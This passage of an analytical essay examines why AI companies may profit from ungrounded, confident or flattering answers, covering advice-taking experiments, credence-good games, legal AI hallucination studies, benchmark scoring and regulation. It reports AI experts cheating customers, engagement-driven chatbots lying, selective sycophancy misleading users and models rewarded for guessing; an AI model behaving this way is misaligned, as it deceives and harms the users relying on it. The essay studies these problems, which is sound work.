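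In Moore's experiment, volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs, according to *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a Crossing Wall Street blog post that reprints a 2009 *New Scientist* report. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. The confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the game. This trend disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but they still gave more weight to confidence.

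The harm seems to come from comparing advisers side by side. Someone who opens the same assistant every day is like the buyer with one adviser, while a voter on Arena is like the buyer with four. El and Zou's models fit this pattern, since their false claims mostly became more common as they learned to win over audiences. The flat trend in sycophancy across 54 models does not fit it, because it suggests that companies have not kept increasing flattery to beat each other.

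Buyers punish overconfidence when they can easily discover it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, gave 377 people, mostly students, the same weight-guessing task with an adviser who was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and unconfident ones about 30%. Some participants learned after each guess how accurate the advice had been, some never learned, and some could pay to learn. The table shows how far people moved from their own estimate towards the advice. A score of 100% means they adopted the advice completely.

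| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference not significant) |
| Unavailable | 93% | 60% |
| For a fee | 77% | 54% |

When feedback was free, advisers who were confident and wrong got the lowest credibility rating, 2.39, compared with 2.98 for those who were unsure and wrong. Accurate advisers scored above 4 whether or not they sounded sure. Without feedback, people rated confident advisers as more credible regardless of accuracy.

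Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback cost money, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Per photograph, the rates were about 13% and 32%. In the toy model with g = 1 and d = 4, the threshold is 20%, so at these rates an ungrounded answer would benefit the company on balance if it sounded confident but not if it sounded doubtful. A company can therefore lower its risk of being caught just by making its answers sound more confident.

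The fee in this experiment was high, at one lottery ticket when participants could win at most two on a photograph. The feedback also came too late for them to change that guess. Opening a link takes little effort and can help immediately. The experiment also measured reactions to confidence, not groundedness.

Repeated experience doesn't always correct buyers' beliefs. In three studies reported in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), people watched advisers predict a stock's performance, including some who did worse than chance. Despite repeated feedback, they continued to overrate the advisers and bet on their predictions too often. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except in situations that offered a lot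 of certainty. An assistant that hedges might do well with such people, even if everyone else prefers a more confident one.

### Can rivals' biases cancel out?

Competition could also help users who face only biased companies, as long as the biases differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proved that under certain conditions a user can do almost as well with several biased assistants as with one that shares her goals exactly. The main condition is that her interests lie within the mix of the providers' interests. There must be weights w1, w2 and so on, none of them negative, and a constant c for which

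w1 × U1 + w2 × U2 + ... + c ≈ u

Here u is the value of an outcome to the user, and U1 and U2 are its values to the providers. The two sides must be close for every action the user might take and every state of the world.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI assistants come from drug companies. Suppose that drugs X and Y each suit half of the patients, and that the right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and the wrong one 0. Company X also cares about patients, so it starts from the same values, but it adds 0.5 when the doctor prescribes drug X and subtracts 0.5 when she prescribes drug Y. Company Y does the reverse. The average of the two companies' payoffs then equals the doctor's.

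If the doctor relies on company X's assistant and it always recommends drug X, half the patients get the right drug. On average the outcome is worth 0.5 to the doctor, 1 to company X and 0 to company Y. Company Y can do better by offering an honest assistant, which the doctor switches to. Every patient then gets the right drug, and the outcome is worth 1 to everyone. More generally, whenever the user could do better, the weighted total of the providers' values could rise too, so at least one provider would gain from making the user a better offer.

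The result holds for a user who tries the assistants and then picks one. Collina and colleagues also proved versions for users who consult all of them, under extra assumptions about what users can learn from those conversations.

In a test of the main condition, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt, then 100 rephrased versions of it. A weighted mix of the rephrased versions came substantially closer to the original judgments than any single version did. Mixes also beat single models at matching film ratings and people's answers to opinion surveys.

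The theorem offers much less protection if all providers share a bias. If both drug companies gained whenever the doctor prescribed any drug instead of none, no set of weights would remove that preference. AI companies may share a bias against grounding, since they all save money by checking less and gain from answers that users like. Rephrased prompts lead to different mistakes, which can cancel out, but models trained on user approval may all make the same ones.

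Users must also be able to tell which assistant serves them best. The doctor in the model knows how each assistant behaves, or can work out during the trial period how well she would do with it, but she can do neither with a credence good. If she chooses the assistant whose answers she likes best, competition will supply answers she likes, whether or not they are grounded.

Adding a competing model can leave users slightly worse off. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that each choose an AI model to offer. In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users and choose different models, which gives users an average quality of 0.85. When a third model that suits both groups fairly well becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and the average falls to 0.84.

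A large majority can also determine which model everyone gets. Suppose the majority prefers one model to every alternative by at least a certain margin, and other users' preferences for or against that model are no stronger than that margin. A formula in the paper then implies that once the majority reaches two-thirds of users, no platform gains by offering a different model. If people who want carefully sourced answers are a minority, they could therefore fail to get them, even though they know exactly what they want.

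### Experiments with AI experts

Economists have a standard game for studying credence goods, which Erlei (2025) ran with both people and AI models in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a big or small problem, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes small problems, and an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, who can also stay away and keep 1.6.

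An expert can cheat by using the cheap treatment on a big problem, using the expensive one on a small problem, or charging for the expensive one after using the cheap one. Erlei compared three sets of rules:

| Rule | What it prevents | Total income that theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 12 |
| Verifiability: customers see which treatment they got | Charging for a treatment they didn't get | 24 |
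| Liability: experts must solve the problem | Leaving a big problem unsolved | 24 |

When people played both roles, only liability made the market more efficient. Verifiability should have worked too, because experts can set prices of 3 and 7. They then make a profit of 1 on either treatment and have no reason to choose the wrong one.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both expert and customer, the customers bought nothing in markets without liability. When people bought from AI experts, the market was generally less efficient than one with human experts. The AI experts still earned substantially more than human experts, at the customers' expense, so a business could profit from using them.

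Under the one rule that Erlei found worked without liability, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal, which customers could see. Experts whose AI aimed for the greatest total benefit then took business from both human experts and experts whose AI was selfish. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. An AI company might likewise win customers by committing to grounded answers, but only if customers could trust that it had trained its assistant that way.

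Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the game for up to 16 rounds, with GPT-5.1 playing both experts and customers. Liability again solved the problem in single-round games, while verifiability helped little. Without liability, experts with a selfish goal or no stated goal tried to cheat throughout. Customers saw their earnings after each round but paid more attention to prices than to the experts' incentives, so they didn't force the experts to become honest.

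Letting customers recognise individual experts had opposite effects depending on the experts' goals. Over 16 rounds, it raised customers' total income from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated goal, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when the experts were selfish. Customers who stayed out of the market would have kept $102. Reputation may work better among people, but these results are a warning for anyone planning to have AI agents choose services for them.

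Verifiability in this game lets customers see which treatment they received but not whether they needed it, much as a user might see that an assistant searched five pages without knowing whether the question required ten. A reader who opens a cited page learns more, because they can test the claim itself. Liability is also stronger in the game than in real life, because the rules make it impossible to leave a problem unsolved, while a court can act only after someone has discovered a bad answer and brought a case.

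### Buyers who pay for reliable sources

Legal research should be one of the best markets for grounded answers. Lawyers need real cases that support what they write, their opponents have a reason to check, and judges can punish mistakes. In the toy model, both q and d should be high.

Companies evidently believe that lawyers care about hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* records that in 2023 LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, while Casetext and Thomson Reuters claimed that their methods eliminated or avoided hallucinations. Stanford researchers tested AI legal tools for the study with more than 200 legal questions. The journal version (2025) reports that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

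Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 17%, while Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). LawNext attributes Westlaw's higher hallucination rate partly to its longer answers. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* describes a case in which Lexis+ AI presented a legal rule as still valid and cited the decision that had overturned it.

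The tools lawyers paid for did better than GPT-4 but fell far short of their advertising. Competition for customers who want grounded answers can reward a company both for improving grounding and for exaggerating it.

The companies have since released newer products, but these studies don't report comparable error rates for them. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases "that do not stand for the principles" the tools attribute to them.

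*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI features that compare laws across all 50 US states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83%.

The comparison favoured STARA in some ways. The researchers tailored its search filters to the questions, while Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query. They also found mistakes in the official answers but corrected them only for STARA, whose score then rose to 92%. The test measured correctness, not groundedness, but a gap of 19 points or more still suggests that the commercial tools were less accurate than the technology allowed, even though their customers pay for accuracy.

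Customers also pay for speed. Westlaw advertises that its state comparisons can "save hours or even days", and LexisNexis makes similar promises. A lawyer who has to read every cited case to be safe loses much of the time saved. So a product that makes checking feel unnecessary may sell better than one that makes checking easy.

Penalties for invented citations have not solved the problem either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. Part of this growth must come from wider use of AI, so it doesn't show that individual lawyers have become more careless. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026, so the problem isn't confined to people without resources.

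When an AI assistant invents legal citations, judges punish the lawyer who files them rather than the company that made the assistant. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two attorneys over AI-invented legal authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of an attorney's false AI citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000. Such penalties might change how lawyers work, but the AI company loses money only if the lawyer blames the product and stops using it.

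Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. The share of citations that were to nonexistent cases or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Including real cases that didn't support the argument would have raised these figures.

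This is evidence that lawyers' troubles have not forced the assistant most people use to improve steadily, but it is not evidence that user preference caused the reversal. Newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did and choose less famous ones, which makes mistakes more likely and also makes a document look more thorough. Legal drafting may also be too small a part of ChatGPT's business for OpenAI to prioritize it.

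The market would respond more strongly to ungrounded answers if they were easier to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built an AI agent that looks up legal citations, and with GPT-5 it caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted in real briefs and other legal texts. However, its F1 score of 55% implies that around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and it needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt. A law firm might accept this for an important brief, but few people would for a question about sleep.

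### Does advertising change the incentives?

ChatGPT began to carry advertising in 2026. With advertising, extra messages can bring in money, which could raise g, the gain from an answer that pleases people and keeps them talking. d could fall, because the company loses less income when a user who pays nothing leaves. If g rose from 1 to 2 and d fell from 10 to 5, ungrounded answers would be profitable as long as fewer than about 29% of users checked them, up from 9%.

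These numbers are invented. Advertising could also help, because it gives a company a reason to keep free users, who would otherwise only cost it money, and could pay for better searching and checking when the company answers their questions.

Advertisers may also care what the answer says. Makers of rival sleep remedies each want an assistant to recommend their own product, and those biases could cancel out, as in the example with the two drug companies. But all of them benefit if the assistant says that sleep remedies work, and no advertiser pays to point out that a trial never measured how long people slept.

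Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, modelled a chatbot that gains only from engagement, which is close to the position of an assistant that depends on advertising. Their chatbot offers emotional support and knows whether the user needs it. The user starts out thinking that the chance of needing support is p and will keep talking only if it seems to be at least x, which is higher than p. The chatbot does best by always telling people who need support that they do, and by telling people who don't need it the same thing with probability

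p/(1 - p) × (1 - x)/x

If p is 20% and x is 50%, the chatbot lies to 25% of the people who don't need support. If the user is more sceptical, with x at 80%, it lies to about 6% of them. Users who already have good information about their own state also hear fewer lies.

In this model, the lies don't make users worse off on average, because users know how often the chatbot lies and discount its messages accordingly. People who use a real assistant don't know how often it lies. If they trust it too much, it can mislead them more often and leave them worse off.

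The model also suggests that sceptical users protect others only if the company treats everyone alike. If 10% of users always open the sources, then with g = 1 and d = 10 the company has just enough incentive to give everyone grounded answers. But an assistant that adapts to each user could learn to give grounded answers to the users who check and smoother ones to everyone else, without anyone at the company intending it. An auditor could look for this by asking the same questions from accounts that regularly open links and accounts that never do.

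## What can AI companies do about it?

Companies decide how to score their models, what to reward in training, which versions to release and how to present answers. They can change each of these to favour grounded answers, although some changes would lose them users or make a model look worse than its rivals.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards guessing, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

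They propose a penalty for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns -t/(1 - t), where t is how sure the model should be before it answers. If a model has a chance p of being right, its average score for answering is

p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t)

The average score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then score 0.6 - 0.4 × 3 = -0.6 on average by answering, so it should decline. Under ordinary grading, with no penalty for errors, it would average +0.6, so it should guess.

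Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, as some school exams do, so that the model can take the penalty for errors into account. They would add the rule to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, because otherwise guessing would still raise a model's score on those benchmarks. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

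A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how accuracy scores can discourage an improvement. It tested four models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple fix. With the fix, a model answered each question twice, compared the answers and declined if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in the table are derived from the published scores.

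| Model | Correct, without and with the fix | Wrong, without and with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% |

The fix lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 percentage points but cut its rate of wrong answers by 30. A company that judged the fix by accuracy alone would reject it, but if the company also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the fix helped all four models at every penalty tested.

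But telling the models the scoring rule was not enough to make them cautious. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The fix costs companies more to run because it calls the model three times for each question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. The experiment gave models no source documents, so it measured whether they avoid false answers, not whether they stay within sources they are given.

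Benchmarks are also only partly the reason models guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which can score its own models however it likes. OpenAI has already accepted a lower accuracy score at least once. GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, but it made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

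Declining too often makes an assistant less useful. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. The paper suggests that a model that declines should at least tell users where to find reliable information. But a model can also decline more often without giving fewer good answers. Two small models on the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave the same share of good answers, 38.8%. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, mainly because Llama declined more of the questions it couldn't answer.

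Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when told they may. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA". The best model, GPT-5-nano, gave information on 0.5% of the species, and the worst on 92%.

### Have benchmarks changed?

Some benchmarks now give credit for declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four well-known ones, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still don't. But these were released between 2019 and 2021, and newer tests matter more.

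One of those is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It cites Kalai and colleagues' argument and uses this score:

score = 100 × (correct answers - wrong answers)/all questions

An error therefore loses as many points as a correct answer gains, which corresponds to t = 0.5. When the test came out in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 score 48 and 46. They scored this high even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

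The penalty changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude is the better choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, but Gemini is probably better for someone who can't check the answers. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2.

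A penalty in one test has little effect if companies compete on another. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Version 4.0 added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. But GPT-5.5 later topped the index despite having difficulty recognizing the limits of its knowledge, as *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports.

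In version 5.0 of the index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucinations for 5%, according to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*. That 5% is enough to discourage unlikely guesses. With these weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's record would gain from answering one more question only if its answer was at least 58% likely to be right. But the other 85% of the score comes from different tests, mostly of practical work such as coding, so a model can still do very well overall while guessing about facts.

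Comparing a model's work with its sources tests whether it stays within them more directly than measuring how often it declines to answer. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The test compares each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. If more benchmarks had this rule, a company couldn't compensate for invented claims with better writing.

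### Rewarding support in training

Benchmarks influence training indirectly, but a company can also change the rewards themselves. OpenAI says a model's behavior depends on which reward signals are used and how they are weighted, so the simplest remedy is to give users' reactions less weight. In Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions, the version that gave them less weight gained fewer of them but lost much less helpfulness than the version that gave them more.

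To encourage grounding, a company that puts less weight on user feedback still needs a separate reward for claims that their cited sources support. But an assistant could earn that reward by saying very little. If a user asks whether the herbal extract helps with sleep, the assistant could reply, "The trial involved 80 adults", and link to the trial. Its citation precision and recall would both be 100%, but the reply wouldn't tell the user whether the extract helps, so the company also has to reward answers that address the question.

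Rewarding only correct answers can also encourage models to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses a finding by Yin that links training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to hallucinations when models use software tools. The training gave no reward for any response without the right number, so a model could never gain by saying it didn't know the answer. A partial reward for declining to answer would remove the incentive to guess, as it would in a benchmark.

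Companies could also pay experts to compare answers with their sources. If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs five minutes to check an answer, checking both answers in 100,000 pairs would take about 17,000 hours and cost $1 million. A large AI company can afford that, but it would get far less data than OpenAI gets from the millions of choices its users make each day. The experts' judgments would therefore need a high weight in training to have much effect.

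How users would react to better grounding depends on what the company changes. On Search Arena, supporting citations won about as many votes as irrelevant ones, so replacing irrelevant links with supporting ones should lose almost no votes. Removing unsupported claims could lose more, because it makes answers shorter and less specific, and users tend to like length and specificity. A company could measure the effect by training two versions of a model that differ only in their reward for grounding and running an A/B test between them. It could then publish the test results and both versions' groundedness scores.

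### Refusing to release a model

A company can also decide that some faults rule out a release, whatever users think of the model. OpenAI adopted such a rule in May 2025, after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and would act on imperfect measurements and testers' impressions. If it had followed this rule a few weeks earlier, its testers' unease might have stopped the update.

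The rule set no threshold for how much hallucination was too much, so OpenAI could follow it strictly or hardly at all. The company also remained interested in what users like. Seven months later, Sam Altman asked for better use of user signals in his "code red" memo.

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that it had already released, citing a rise in content flags rather than poor grounding. It is therefore unclear whether the company would hold back a popular model just because its answers were less well grounded. Doing so could be expensive for a company with strong competitors.

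A blocking rule also needs a test, which OpenAI lacked for sycophancy in April 2025. A test of grounding would be feasible. If 11% of claims in the current version lack support, as in Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, the company would need to check about 16,000 claims from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. It would need somewhat more if unsupported claims tend to occur together in the same answers. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims, and software can do most of the checking.

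The company would then have to say in advance what increase it would accept. Otherwise, staff who want to launch a popular model could always argue that one percentage point is too small to matter.

### Expressing doubt without withholding the answer

An assistant that isn't sure can give its best answer and say how unsure it is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that this is better than declining to answer, because models are poor at identifying which of their answers are wrong.

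A model's confidence scores can match its overall accuracy without helping anyone find its errors. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score. Researchers measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

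Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, the model would have to lose 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 38, getting 36 right and two wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its correct answers. They call this loss a "utility tax" and say that companies are often unwilling to accept it.

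One proposal is "faithful uncertainty", which means that a model's wording should match its internal uncertainty, or how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model that would always give the same date can state it plainly, while one that would give several different dates should say it isn't sure. This should be easier than avoiding all errors, because the model has to be accurate only about its own uncertainty, not about the world. It would still make confident mistakes, which only better knowledge could prevent.

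Training a model to admit uncertainty is difficult because its knowledge changes as it learns. An example that teaches it to say "I'm not sure" about a fact becomes misleading once it knows the fact. Training on people's preferences can also make models more confident.

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer confident answers. They reply that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that an assistant can mark one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the whole answer. This would limit the annoyance, but they offer no preference data to show that users would choose the hedged answer to a factual question. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, which suggests that the objection has some merit. Search Arena provides better evidence for Yona and colleagues' position, since its voters didn't seem to mind caveats much.

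Their method alone also wouldn't make an answer grounded. A model might be completely confident, based on its training, that a herbal extract is safe, even though the trial it was given doesn't show that. Its uncertainty could still help determine when it should search. Yona and colleagues say that current search agents often use tools unnecessarily because they can't judge which questions they could answer without them.

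### Labels, sources and a choice of tone

Companies can also show confidence separately from the text, as a label or a percentage. *When Should I Trust This?*, a study by a team that included several people who worked at Meta, tested this on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The screenshots had a confidence label or percentage, icons for sources, sources with cautious or confident wording, or none of these.

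On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. The same people also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect answers at 3.62. The confidence marking therefore influenced them as much as whether the answer was true, so unreliable markings can do harm.

The experiment also suggests that admitting doubt does little harm to the rating, which fell by only 0.15 points. After the researchers told participants whether the answer had been correct, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence marking and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. A company therefore has some reason to admit doubt if users will find out whether an answer was correct, but they usually won't find that out about a summary of a medical trial.

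The two-part design also shows that correctness matters much more once people know about it. Learning that an answer was wrong lowered trust by 1.42 points, and learning that it was right raised trust by 0.45. The kind of label people had seen no longer made a significant difference.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight AI users, who understood confidence in conflicting ways. Some thought a percentage was the chance the answer was right. One took it to mean how closely the answer followed its source, and another thought high confidence meant the assistant had already checked. Someone with the last view might check less because of a label meant to encourage checking.

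Showing the evidence for a grounded answer would be clearer than giving a confidence score, because users could check the evidence instead of having to trust the assistant's assessment of itself. Interviewees liked designs that displayed the relevant passage from a source because they could see the basis for a claim without searching a whole page. For the herbal extract, an assistant could put the trial's sentence about falling asleep nine minutes sooner beside the claim it supports, and mark "The extract is safe to take every night" as having no source.

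Some users mainly want a friendlier assistant. A company can let them choose a tone, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, so that their preference doesn't make everyone's answers warmer. This helps only if the tone leaves the content unchanged. A warm assistant can say, "I'm sorry you're sleeping badly", but it shouldn't add that the extract will help someone sleep longer. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors even though their training examples were meant to differ only in style. A company could check for this by asking the same questions in every tone and comparing the claims in the answers.

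### When every statement is true

Even an assistant that makes only true, well-sourced statements can mislead people by choosing which ones to make. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied this with a mathematical model. A user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

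1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, like a news story about a rare allergic reaction.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks at random. If it is being sycophantic, it picks the one that better supports what she has just said.
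4. The user revises her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. She assumes that the chatbot picked at random.

Each fact multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in the direction it points. 40% of the facts she hears from an impartial chatbot are misleading. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot tells her a misleading fact unless both of its facts point towards the truth, so 1 - 0.6², or 64%, of the facts it tells her are misleading, even though all of them are true. Once she has heard 12 more misleading facts than helpful ones, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

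Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that could invent facts and always flattered her, and less often when the chatbot could report only true facts. But even if only 10% of its replies were sycophantic, it misled her significantly more often than an impartial chatbot.

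Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. She was much harder to mislead, but a truthful chatbot that was sycophantic in at least 20% of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Truthful chatbots were even more effective at misleading her than those that invented facts. The researchers suspect that selective truths leave fewer signs of bias for her to detect.

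The model leaves out much of real life. Its user has no other source of information and hears only one fact at a time. If the chatbot reported both facts, it would have nothing to select. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people made better decisions after talking to a chatbot that mostly argued for their side, probably because it raised points they had missed. But those conversations lasted about three minutes, and the model is more relevant to people who return to the same worry repeatedly.

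Citation precision and recall can't detect this kind of bias, because a one-sided selection of supported claims can score 100% on both. A company could look for it by asking the same question as a believer and as a sceptic, then comparing which evidence the assistant mentions. Vykopal and colleagues used such pairs, but compared only how many of the claims had support. If the choice of evidence changes with the user's opinion, the company can penalise the difference in training. Users could then like the assistant somewhat less, since Naveed and Fain's participants found an objective assistant less satisfying than an ordinary one.

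## What can regulators and courts do about it?

A company that spends more on grounding its answers may lose users to a rival that doesn't. Regulation can reduce that disadvantage by holding both to the same standard. So far, regulators and claimants have mostly relied on older laws against false advertising, careless advice and defamation, which cover some ungrounded answers much better than others.

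### False claims about accuracy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about their products. In one case, Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the tool was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text, according to National Law Review's *Workado settles FTC over alleged misrepresentations AI accuracy*.

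Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues* notes that the FTC approved a final order against Workado on 28 August 2025. The order barred the company from making claims about its detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado also had to keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and file four annual compliance reports. It could still sell the same detector without the 98% claim, because the order didn't require it to build a better one.

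Texas brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises patients' records for hospitals, a use for which grounding matters more. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the Texas Attorney General found its accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces agreed to describe its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. The company denied wrongdoing, and the settlement was not financial, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

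A claim like the one Pieces made is very hard to support. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. A more modest claim would take much less work to support. For example, a company could estimate a citation precision of 90% to within about two percentage points by checking 1,000 randomly chosen citations. Regulators are still working out what evidence to require for claims about AI performance, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025).

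These cases can help companies that ground their answers. Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers. If regulators punished false promises such as "hallucination-free" citations, buyers could trust the remaining promises more.

But deception law mainly covers what a company promises about its product, so a company that promises nothing about accuracy can give ungrounded answers with much less legal risk. It may also be safer keeping its groundedness scores private than publishing one that turns out to be too high. A regulator could argue that a link placed after a sentence implies that the linked page supports it, which would bring bad citations under the same law. That would extend the law well beyond cases like Workado's.

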